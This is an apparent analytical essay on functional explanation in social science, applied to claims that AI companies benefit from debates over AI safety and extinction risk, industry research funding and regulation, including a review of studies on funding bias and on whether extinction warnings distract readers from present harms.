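The philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed that many Marxists used functional explanation carelessly, but he thought Marx's theory of history made no sense without it. In his essays in Roemer's collection, he explained a practice by the effect it would have, which avoided treating a later effect as the cause of an earlier practice. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones would help them fly, and this was already true before the bones developed.

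Cohen supported such explanations with what he called consequence laws, under which a practice comes about whenever it would have a certain effect. Suppose factories grow in industries where larger factories would cut costs, and stay small where they would not. This pattern suggests that factories grow because size saves money, even if nobody knows whether their managers planned it or competition eliminated the smaller ones. Cohen concluded that we can know that a function explains something before we know how, just as someone who has never heard of oxygen can know that a match caught fire because it was struck.

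But he did not think usefulness was enough to explain a practice. He imagined ten societies, each about to fall apart for lack of a religion. A prophet visits all ten, but only one accepts his teaching, because its people like his looks. The other nine collapse. The surviving society did need a religion, but that need does not explain why it has one.

In his own essay, Elster conceded that it was "hard to fault" consequence laws in principle, but he raised practical objections. Historians often have too few cases to establish a law, since capitalism, for example, arose only once. He thought they would do better to look for the mechanism than to collect more cases. He also objected that claims that a practice is the best one for some purpose are very hard to check. In his example from Veyne, submission in the ancient world followed a consequence law, yet the benefit to the rulers did not explain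 it. Anyone who relies on such a law therefore has to rule out third factors, and tracing the mechanism is often the surest way to do so.

Allen Wood, a philosopher who wrote on Marx, accepted that Marx's own functional explanations were defective, but accused Elster of attacking a caricature of the method. The charge is only partly fair. Elster distinguished four versions of functionalism and mostly criticized the crudest, which treats a practice's benefit as sufficient proof that the benefit explains it. No careful philosopher defends that version, but Elster chose it because he thought it was the most common in Marxist writing, and his criticism applies to anyone who still argues that way.

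*Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* (Schwartz 2022, first printed in 1993) turns Elster's demand for mechanisms into a defence of functional explanation. Schwartz argues that a functional explanation is sound if a mechanism connects the benefit to the practice, and that mechanisms provide a better basis for such explanations than Cohen's laws do. Schwartz also rejects Elster's complaint that functional explanations require strange collective beings such as "capital". Wright's replies to his students help to show why no such beings are needed. Competition that favours profitable firms works through the decisions of individual managers, owners and buyers, even if none of them chose the firms' features for the sake of profit.

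Harold Kincaid, a philosopher of social science, argued that indirect evidence can be enough to support a functional explanation. In *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science*, he held that such explanations are common in some of the best current research and can be compelling in particular cases. A researcher might show, for example, that a practice lasts where it brings a benefit and dies out where it does not, after allowing for other differences between the places. Similarly, doctors had good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer before anyone understood how. Philip Pettit defended functional explanation on different grounds, arguing that a function explains how resilient a practice would be, whatever had first produced it.

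Cohen was also less worried than Elster about finding intentions. He thought Marxists had become too afraid of sounding like conspiracy theorists. He cited the historian Christopher Hill's account of English nobles and gentry who defended the bishops in 1641 because they doubted they could control the state without the church. Powerful people meet in government, at work and at leisure, and they may arrive at a common policy without meeting all together. Cohen's example is convincing because Hill had evidence of what the nobles and gentry thought. A critic of AI companies needs similar evidence, such as internal messages or employee testimony.

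These replies show that a critic need not trace every step of a feedback loop, but the critic still needs some evidence that the practice continues because it brings the benefit. Comparisons can provide that evidence, but they work poorly for AI because there are only a few leading companies, and these share investors, staff and suppliers. Elster's advice to look for the mechanism is therefore more useful here than for shoe factories, which number in the thousands.

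### A partial loop from the history of eugenics

Donald MacKenzie's history of British statistics shows how much a critic can explain with an incomplete mechanism. MacKenzie argued that eugenics, the movement to improve the human population through selective breeding, suited the interests of the professional middle class in nineteenth-century Britain. Members of that class had the education to develop eugenic ideas, and schools and universities had tested and ranked them by merit throughout their youth. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, found no sign in MacKenzie's account that they took up eugenics because they had calculated that it would serve them.

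Ylikoski added two feedback processes to fill the gap. As professionals developed eugenics, they made it fit their own experience more closely, so it appealed to more people like them. Once it was established among them, anyone who switched to a rival ideology might have lost credibility. Both processes can operate even if every supporter sincerely believes in the cause.

Ylikoski still judged the explanation weak, because it was not clear what MacKenzie wanted to explain. The class's interests and experience may explain why most eugenicists were professionals, but not why there was a eugenics movement at all, since professionals might have taken up some other social theory. Interests can explain why people chose one available option over the others, but only if the historian says what the others were.

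### The five "decoys" of the AI industry

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) make one of the most ambitious recent arguments of this kind in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*. They describe AI as a project in which "AI brokers" (investors, companies and their allies) build networks of wealth and power. They use the term "decoy" for a topic that draws attention to technical or legal details and away from those networks. They argue that some decoys are deliberate and others are the work of well-meaning people who believe they are challenging the industry, but that both kinds help it.

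The table sets out what they claim about each of the five decoys, and how the benefit might keep the debate going.

| Decoy | What people debate | How the industry benefits | How the benefit might sustain the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | What AI is and what it can do | A vague term lets companies push AI into more sectors | Investors and funders favour work on "AI", so more people join the debate |
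| Inevitability | When advanced AI will come and how to shape it | Investors and governments provide money and support | The money pays for data centres, which make the predictions more believable |
| Disruption | How many jobs AI will replace | Managers can present ordinary restructuring as progress | They give no clear path |
| Safety | How to make AI systems safe | The public worries less, and companies can sell "safe" products | Companies sponsor safety conferences and research |
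| Regulatory | Which rules should govern AI | Established firms help to write rules that hold back newcomers | Firms that gain power have more influence over the next rules |

Vertesi and colleagues mostly make benefit claims about the industry's gains. Their central thesis, that attention to decoys helps to sustain the industry, is a claim about the decoys' effects. It could be true even if the debates continue for reasons unrelated to the industry. People might keep discussing AI safety because they are afraid of AI, and AI companies might profit from the discussion by luck.

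A practice can begin for one reason and continue for another, so Vertesi and colleagues' phrase "regardless of who constructs or nurtures them" is not in itself a mistake. Cohen quoted Marx's remark that the plague of the 1340s was only the pretext for England's first Statute of Labourers, because laws of that kind lasted for centuries after the plague. But a critic who sets aside where a practice came from has to explain why it lasted, and Vertesi and colleagues need evidence for that explanation.

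They make at least one persistence claim outright, arguing that nobody can settle what AI is because "maintaining the conceptual ambiguity of AI serves the interests of AI brokers." This is a functional explanation if it means that the benefit keeps the term vague, and an intentional one if it means that the brokers keep it vague on purpose. A problem for both explanations is that researchers and philosophers were already arguing over what counts as machine intelligence in the 1950s, long before these companies existed. The companies' interests may explain why they use a vague word in their marketing, but the difficulty of defining intelligence is probably enough to explain why scholars still disagree about it.

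Of the loops they describe, the one for inevitability is the most complete. Predictions of a certain future attract investment, which pays for data centres and chips. With enough investment, the industry may become "too big to fail", and the future its leaders predicted looks more certain. Each step is plausible, and the loop would work even if everyone who repeated the prediction believed it. But they do not show that building data centres leads people to repeat the prediction, or that the prediction attracted much of the money. Researchers could compare towns where residents stopped a data centre with similar towns where companies built one, and see whether people in the towns with data centres became more likely to think that AI was inevitable.

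Their account of funding relies mostly on imitation to explain how a debate could grow quickly, although it also looks like a loop at first. In 2023, they write, entrepreneurs, academics and civil society groups had to present their work as advancing or criticising AI to get money. Funders moved towards AI as well, and others followed because they were afraid of being left behind. A charity that funds AI research because other charities do would act the same way whether or not AI companies gained from it. Elster's loop has to pass through the group that benefits, and here it does so only for investors who own shares in the companies. The release of ChatGPT is also an obvious third factor, since it could have drawn in both the investors and the critics.

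The same difficulty affects safety. If AI systems become more capable, companies become more valuable and people have more reason to worry about safety. Safety research and company wealth would then grow together even if neither helped the other. Vertesi and colleagues also assume that safety talk distracts from other harms, an assumption that at least one experiment has tested directly.

They name two benefits of safety talk that work in different ways. Reassuring the public helps every company, so each has a reason to leave it to others. Standing out as the safest company helps one firm at the expense of its rivals, which gives that firm its own reason to talk about safety. Amodei's claim that responsible practices attract recruits to Anthropic describes a benefit of the second kind. It may well explain why Anthropic talks about safety, but the explanation would be an intentional one about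 a single company, and it would not explain why an academic with no tie to the industry works on the same subject.

Vertesi and colleagues' treatment of regulation comes closest to Elster's "heads I win, tails you lose". In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license AI developers. Vertesi and colleagues suggest that established firms gain from such rules if they help to write them. When Altman later supported President Trump's order to remove barriers to AI, they took this too as a sign that companies know how to stay on good terms with those in power. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but using both requires a prediction about when companies will ask for rules and when they will oppose them. One such prediction would be that companies support whatever the current government wants. A company that fought a popular government policy at its own expense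 would count against it.

As Elster would have predicted, Vertesi and colleagues turn to intentions where their explanation lacks a feedback loop. They first say that the misdirection may be "intentional or not", but later they write of decoys "nurtured by AI brokers" and of "backroom deals", and they conclude that "the game is rigged." Powerful people do sometimes act on a shared view of their interests, as Cohen pointed out about the English gentry. Altman's testimony is good evidence that he wanted a licensing agency, but it does not show that he or anyone else wanted to keep critics busy with the wrong subject.

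### Describing how power is built

The best defence of Vertesi and colleagues is that they describe how people build power and do not propose a law about why decoys exist. They borrow the idea of "network-making power" from the sociologist Manuel Castells, who studied how Rupert Murdoch expanded his media empire. On this account, powerful people decide what a network is for and whom it connects, and they draw others into their plans. Vertesi and colleagues also hold that technologies and the social arrangements around them shape each other as they develop, which they call co-construction. A critic who helps a company make its product fairer becomes one of the people building the industry, whatever the critic intends. To show this, Vertesi and colleagues need only describe what the critic's work contributed, without showing that the contribution keeps criticism going.

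On this reading, Elster's five conditions do not apply, and most of the paper's argument still stands. Vertesi and colleagues also do not treat every law as a decoy, although their strongest statements suggest otherwise. They prefer the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates how large "gatekeeper" companies deal with others, to its AI Act, which mostly regulates the technology and often lets firms assess their own risks. They also recommend stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains. They therefore distinguish rules that limit concentrated power from rules that leave it alone, and researchers could test whether the first kind reduces that power more.

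But to use this defence, they would have to either give up the claim that AI has no settled definition because the confusion helps brokers, or support it with evidence about what those brokers did. Their advice to critics also assumes that the industry would be weaker if critics turned from safety and bias to finance and ownership. Describing how critics became involved does not show how much their involvement matters.

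Vertesi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it matters much whether critics debate the definition of AI. They argue that the network is hard to hold to account because it re-forms when someone removes one part of it. If the industry can replace a chief executive or move work to another country, it may also manage without those critics. Vertesi and colleagues could answer that public participation is harder to replace, since they hold that the industry's power depends on it. A fall in investment after critics had changed the subject would support that answer, if nothing else explained the fall.

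## Mechanisms by which a benefit can keep a practice going

A critic who claims that a practice persists because it benefits someone has to say how the benefit keeps it going. Social scientists call this a mechanism, meaning the actors, actions and links through which a cause produces its effect. The sociologists Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg argued for such explanations in their edited collection *Social Mechanisms* (1998), and Hedström and Ylikoski refined the approach in a 2010 review. On their view, a correlation between two social facts is unexplained until someone shows how people's situations and actions connect them.

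### From conditions to actions to outcomes

Many of these writers use a diagram by the American sociologist James Coleman. It places a social condition at the top left, a social outcome at the top right, and individuals below. In Coleman's explanations, the condition shapes what people want, believe and can do (the arrow down), people act accordingly (the arrow across), and their actions add up to the outcome (the arrow up). A direct arrow across the top would show only that the condition leads to the outcome.

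Coleman illustrated this with Max Weber's thesis that Protestant teaching helped produce capitalism by giving believers values that led them to work and save in certain ways. Coleman thought Weber had neglected the last step, because he did not show how the conduct of many thrifty individuals combined into an economic system.

Critics of AI companies can make the same omission. Competition may make managers want faster releases, and they may then cut safety tests, but the harm to the public depends on how the companies' decisions combine. If one company still tests for months and publishes the flaws it finds, its rivals can repair similar flaws in their own models, so their short tests do less damage.

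A feedback loop also needs a link from the outcome back to the starting conditions. One way to represent this link is to repeat Coleman's diagram, so that the outcome of one round becomes a condition of the next. For example, a company pays for a favourable study, the study raises sales, and the company has more to spend on research the following year.

Hedström and Ylikoski argue that an explanation can take lower-level mechanisms for granted if there is good reason to think they exist, and that the question determines how much detail is needed. This is their reply to the objection that the demand for mechanisms has no stopping point. A sceptic can argue that if "investors like speed, so companies cut tests" needs a mechanism, then so does "the manager wanted a bonus, so she cut the tests", and the search could continue down to her brain cells.

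Ylikoski's earlier theory of explanation makes this reply more precise. He holds that an explanation tells us why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative, so it should include whatever made the difference between them. To explain why a company tests for days instead of months, we should mention the manager's bonus if she would have decided differently without it. We can leave out her brain cells, because a manager with a quite different brain would probably have responded to the bonus in the same way. This rule doesn't settle every case, since two critics can choose different alternatives. A link that everyone takes for granted can also turn out to be false, so the critic has to examine how it works once a rival explanation casts doubt on it.

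### Six possible feedback loops

At least six processes can connect a benefit to the survival of the practice that produces it. The simplest is deliberate design, in which someone expects the benefit and acts to obtain it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies' funding of research with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies sought out research that might shift the blame for disease away from smoking. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds also worked with politicians to block government funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed the industry. A company can do such things alone, so evidence of design does not by itself show that companies coordinated.

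Profitable firms can also outlast others without anyone understanding why they are profitable. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, although none of them chose it for the petrol. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter used similar ideas in their 1982 theory of the firm, in which firms follow routines and the routines of profitable firms spread as those firms expand. This process probably works slowly among leading AI developers, because there are few of them and investors can keep an unprofitable one running for years.

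In selective funding, an outside funder takes the place of the market. The funder gives money to people whose work already suits it, and their projects grow.

Hiring and departures can change an organisation in a similar way, even if every employee's views stay the same. People apply to organisations they like, managers choose applicants who fit in, and those who disagree tend to leave. Karpf, for example, predicted that outside evaluators at Anthropic would eventually apply for jobs there. Dismissals can also change an organisation. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) mention in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models. Google described her departure as a resignation. Either way, it changed who worked at the company and may have taught those who remained to choose safer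 subjects.

A benefit can keep a practice going when people learn from reward and punishment, repeating what has benefited them and avoiding what has hurt them. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how tobacco companies found research less threatening, and therefore worth funding, once it dropped the link to tobacco. A scientist who notices this may leave tobacco out of the next proposal too.

The sixth process is imitation. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations facing uncertainty copy others that seem legitimate or successful. Copying can spread a practice to places where it brings no benefit. In the same year, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published a study of American cities that adopted civil service reforms between 1880 and 1935. A city's own characteristics helped predict whether it adopted the reforms early, but not whether it adopted them late.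 They concluded that the later cities were following what had become accepted practice.

Imitation forms a feedback loop only if people copy a practice because of its apparent benefit. The 2026 simulation study *Nothing Deceives Like Success* isolates this kind of copying. Its simulated scientists prefer theories that appear successful, regardless of the reputation of the people who hold them.

These processes can run together, but they predict different evidence.

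| Process | What one should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate design | Plans or messages that mention the benefit before the decision | The people in charge learned of the benefit only afterwards |
| Survival of profitable firms | Firms with the practice grow faster or last longer, while few firms change their ways | The practice spreads mainly because existing firms take it up |
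| Selective funding | Recipients held their views before the first payment, and their groups then grew faster | Recipients' groups grow no faster than those of similar researchers without the money |
| Hiring and departures | Newcomers differ from the people who leave, while those who stay keep their views | Views change as much among those who stay as in the whole organisation |
| Learning from reward | The same person or firm repeats the practice when it pays and drops it when it stops paying | The practice continues long after the reward has ended |
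| Imitation | Followers adopt the practice after a prominent organisation does | Organisations that know nothing of one another adopt it at the same time |

### How funding can bias a field of honest researchers

Suppose 50 researchers in a field use methods that tend to favour industry, and 50 use methods that tend to find fault with it. Companies fund only the industry-friendly group, which grows by 20% a year as it recruits students, while the critical group stays the same size. After five years the industry-friendly group has 50 × 1.2⁵, or about 124, members. It now makes up 71% of the field (124 of 174 researchers), though nobody has changed their mind and no critic has left.

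Persuasion could produce the same percentage. If the field stayed at 100 people and 21 of the 50 critics changed sides, the industry-friendly group would again make up 71%. A rule that protected researchers from pressure by their sponsors might prevent those changes of side, but it would not prevent the first outcome. Ending the funding would not reverse the first outcome either, because the share would stay at 71% if both groups then stopped growing.

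Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call the first process industrial selection. They argue that it requires researchers who differ in their methods, a system that rewards productive researchers, and companies that can choose whom to fund.

Holman and Bruner's historical case is a group of drugs that doctors prescribed in the 1980s to suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and his group judged them by whether patients died, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, whom drug companies funded, judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth,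 who had used the same methods before the companies paid him, kept his funding and became influential. The quicker test became standard even among researchers without industry funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate that Holman and Bruner cite, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

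Companies might still have influenced these researchers without the researchers noticing. To rule this out, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which funding cannot affect a researcher's methods or judgement. It contains 20 researchers who choose between giving a drug and withholding it. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, so the drug does harm. In every round, each researcher tests the option they think is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update their belief from their own results and their neighbours'.

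The researchers differ in productivity, running between 50 and 100 trials a round. Their methods also differ, and some make the drug look better than it is. In each round there is a 2% chance that one of them leaves. The replacement starts with random beliefs and learns a method from one of the others. A researcher who runs twice as many trials as a colleague is twice as likely to pass on their method.

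In one set of runs, industry funds every researcher whose method makes the drug appear to work more than 48% of the time, three percentage points above the true rate. Industry can select researchers this way only because their methods differ. The money pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round, so funded researchers contribute more of the evidence that others see and train more of the newcomers. When methods vary a lot, the simulated field often settles on the harmful drug even without industry money. Industry money makes this more likely, and larger grants increase the likelihood further.

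Holman and Bruner then added a public agency that funds any researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round. This makes the bias worse. A researcher who could run 60 trials alone runs 80 with industry's help, and so qualifies for public money too. The agency improves the outcome only if it ignores industry-funded trials when deciding whom to fund.

The model shows that funding can bias a field without corrupting anyone, though it still changes people's minds. Neighbours of the funded researchers reasonably update their beliefs on slanted evidence, so selecting some researchers can lead them to honestly persuade others.

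In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) objected that industry in this model knows in advance how favourable each researcher's results will be, which no real company could know. In their own simulation, a company starts out not knowing the tendencies of 100 scientists and learns from the results of those it funds. Half the time it chooses at random, to avoid committing too early. Over 400 rounds it still often prevents the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and it does so more easily when their methods vary more. Adding a second funder that gives out money at random counteracts much of the bias. Their simulation did not include a merit-based funder, so it does not show how random funding would compare with merit-based funding.

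Elster's conditions for a functional explanation only partly fit this process. The researchers need not intend the effect on their field or its benefit to industry, but the funder recognises that benefit and acts on it. A critic therefore needs evidence of why the funder renewed some grants and ended others, but does not need to show that any scientist was dishonest.

Selection can act on studies as well as people, when a company publishes the results that suit it. The choice of statistical rules can have a similar effect. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues point out that Meta's research on the benefits of its platform for well-being used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1). Studies of the 2020 US election on which Meta collaborated used a stricter procedure. In one, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value rose from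 0.015 to 0.076 when the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, so they did not count the fall as significant. It would still have passed the lenient threshold. Such corrections are normal when a study tests many outcomes, so the difference does not show that anyone chose a rule to suit Meta.

### What researchers have measured in AI

Older studies documented close ties between industry and AI research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites Abdalla and Abdalla's finding that a large majority of the computer science faculty they studied had received money from or worked for large technology companies. In 2022, Abeba Birhane and colleagues reported growing ties to such companies in 100 highly cited machine learning papers. In 2023, Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported that almost 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. These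 ties may or may not have changed what anyone studied.

More recent measurements depend on how a connection is defined. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) counted the companies that authors thanked for funding. At ten leading AI conferences, the share of industry-funded papers rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of the data. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 28% of language-processing papers over the whole period, and more than a third in 2024, had at least one author from industry. Counting funding acknowledgements misses companies' own staff and any support that authors leave out, while counting affiliations misses grants to academics.

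Industry-funded papers attract more attention. In Gnewuch and colleagues' data for 2018 to 2022, they had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers without funding. But the correlation between funding and citations was weak, at 0.133. Gnewuch and colleagues interpret this as funding accounting for 13.3% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%. Differences in subject matter were also small. Industry-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for those with none. But categories as broad as "computer vision" could hide large differences in the questions researchers ask.

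Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at narrower topics in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They compared generative AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, searching titles and abstracts for terms related to risks in everyday use, such as medical applications, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with these risks. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with extinction. But the gap is only two percentage points, and the low figure for universities needs another explanation. One possibility, which they also discuss, is that companies hold most of the data on how people use AI systems. The companies also devoted slightly more of their output to safety and reliability, 16% against 12%.

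The fastest change appears in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Research on AI safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,290. *Whose Safety?* attributes a shift in political attention to the safety movement's "political and monetary influence", but it counted topics, not grants. The growth could have come from new students, researchers who switched subjects, or both, and the release of ChatGPT gave all of them a reason to take an interest.

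The most detailed evidence on selection comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% of the papers had recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through employment, funding or collaboration, but only 20% of the papers made such ties visible. The top 10% of authors had 79% of the industry support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work.

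Industrial selection would produce that pattern, since companies gain when researchers trace harm to users instead of product design. But companies may also approach scientists who are already famous, and scientists may change their subject after receiving money. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish these possibilities. Their figures on disclosure also create a problem for the policy that worked in Holman and Bruner's model, because a public agency cannot ignore industry-funded work if it doesn't know which work that is, as Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto had warned.

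None of these studies separates selection from persuasion. To do so, researchers could follow scientists for several years before and after they apply for a grant, and compare those who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. If the winners' topics and conclusions changed more than the losers', the money changed what they did. If neither group changed but the winners hired more students, selection is the better explanation. This design would miss scientists who changed their subject before applying because they knew what the funder wanted. To detect them, researchers could also compare what scientists worked on before and after a funder announced a new programme.

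The same test applies to the foundations that pay for much AI safety research. Silva and Oduro, drawing on work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describe safety researchers as a community with shared methods, a shared concern about catastrophe and overlapping funding networks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, observes that AI safety philanthropy is concentrated in the United States, and warns that foundations close to governments can attach conditions to their grants. Both papers give reasons to investigate, but neither measures how the money affected anyone's research. Gnewuch and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of foundation money, because they put foundations and public agencies in a single category.

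Foundations usually announce which topics they want to support, so it would be unsurprising if their funding affected which topics researchers study, and the foundations' intentions would explain the effect. A critic who makes a persistence claim must also claim that the research benefits the foundation, perhaps by giving it influence over policy, and that the foundation keeps paying for that reason. Critics of the industry have funders too. Strauss and colleagues received money from the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation, which may also have chosen researchers whose concerns they already shared.

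### Why a practice would survive pressure

Evidence that a benefit has kept a practice going is often unavailable. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, argues that a benefit can still explain why the practice would survive if something threatened it. He imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between posts that would push it back if anything knocked it off course. As long as nothing does, the posts have no effect. They explain why the ball would keep to its line after a knock, but not why it started to roll straight or why it is doing so now.

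His social example is golf clubs. Suppose they spread only because people enjoy hitting a ball, but they also help well-off members make business contacts. If fees rose sharply, members would reconsider their membership, notice the contacts they stood to lose, and mostly stay. The contacts would then explain why golf clubs are resilient, even if they had nothing to do with why the clubs exist.

An AI company might likewise keep its safety tests short out of habit. If a new manager lengthened them and customers left for a rival, the company would probably shorten them again. This claim is weaker than a persistence claim because it concerns what would happen under pressure, which the practice may never face. Pettit adds that a practice able to survive pressure has often survived some already. The best place to look for evidence is therefore in past attempts to change the practice.

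Pettit also sets a limit on such explanations. In 1945 the sociologists Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore argued that unequal rewards exist because they attract people to important jobs that few would otherwise want. Suppose this benefit is real and the system begins to break down. Everyone might notice the loss, but nobody could restore the system alone, and each person might leave the effort to others. Pettit concludes that the benefit explains the system's resilience only if a central body, such as a government, would step in to repair it.

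The public reassurance that Vertesi and colleagues attribute to talk about AI safety helps every company, so it may not give any single company enough reason to keep that talk going. If companies stopped sponsoring safety conferences, this shared benefit would lead them to resume only if one company gained enough to pay for the conferences alone, or if a body such as the Frontier Model Forum organised the payments. Anthropic's recruitment advantage can sustain its responsible practices without such a body, because Anthropic itself would lose recruits if it dropped those practices.

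### Explaining an outcome by people's positions

Some explanations of unplanned harm do not involve a benefit. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel described a teacher who decides in advance that only one student will receive an A. Mary gets it because she wrote the best paper. The quality of her paper explains why she received the A instead of another student, but not why there was only one. Even if every student had written a brilliant paper, only one would have received an A.

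The philosopher Sally Haslanger developed this idea in 2016. She explains people's choices partly by their positions in a social structure, which make some options much harder to choose than others. In one of her examples, Larry and Lisa have a baby and cannot afford childcare. Lisa earns less, as women generally do, so they decide she should give up her job. Their reasons explain their own decision, but an explanation of why so many other couples decide the same way has to include the wages and childcare costs they all face.

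A critic of the AI industry can argue similarly. If investors support only a few developers and choose those that release models first, hasty developers will lead the industry, whoever runs them. An executive's ambition might explain why OpenAI leads instead of a rival, but not why the leader is in a hurry. Ylikoski argues that such large-scale and individual explanations often answer slightly different questions, and when they do, they do not compete.

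Structural explanations of this kind can support a harm claim without a persistence claim, but the critic needs evidence that other people in the same position would have acted the same way. If a new chief executive doubled the time for safety tests and the company kept its investors and customers, the structure would have constrained the previous chief executive less than the critic supposed.

A structure can also depend on decisions that someone could change. Mary's classmates could not have earned a second A by working harder, but the teacher could have awarded one.

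## Does talk of human extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of the AI industry argue that warnings of human extinction distract from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, sexual deepfakes and lost jobs, and that this distraction benefits AI companies. Vertesi and colleagues' "safety decoy" is one version of this argument. The argument became common after May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

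Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made the critics' case that year in *Scientific American* and also complained that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or from academics with industry money. A *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages investment, weakens calls for regulation and lets a few executives dominate the debate. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the extinction narrative as an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from personal data. The worry extends beyond the industry's opponents. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers.

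Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. Cigarette makers delayed regulation by asking for more evidence of harm, while AI executives, on this account, delay it by pointing to future dangers. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably didn't need a secret meeting, because each could see that the message worked. This explanation relies on convergence and on what the executives intended, but the evidence is mostly about timing and includes nothing they wrote or said about their reasons.

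The argument combines two claims, that warnings of extinction distract from present harms and that this distraction helps AI companies. The second claim needs to be about specific companies, because warnings that help OpenAI may not help Meta. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, complained that speculation about catastrophe was crowding out more immediate problems.

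The harm claim is that present harms receive less attention than they would have without warnings about extinction. Coverage of deepfakes could double and the claim could still be true, if coverage would otherwise have tripled. The claim concerns the amount of attention, not the share. If a newspaper that publishes 90 articles a year on present harms adds ten on extinction, the share of these articles devoted to present harms falls from 100% to 90%, but the number stays at 90.

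### What the warnings do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of human extinction distracts individual readers from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants were divided into four groups. One group read about AI's threat to human existence, one about its present harms and one about its benefits, each in the form of five headlines with their opening lines. The fourth read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups.

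Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about extinction changed their ratings of present harms. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so the table gives the p-values they adjusted for the number of tests.

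| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | Not measured | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Not measured | Not measured | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

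Participants who read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But their concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose. In the third experiment, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

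The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the third. The range of effects compatible with the third experiment, estimated from its unadjusted p-value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall of 0.42 is therefore unlikely among Americans, but a small one is still possible, and nobody repeated the test in Britain. Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Sympathy for the people who issue the warnings probably did not shape the result, since Hoes called their scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced it.

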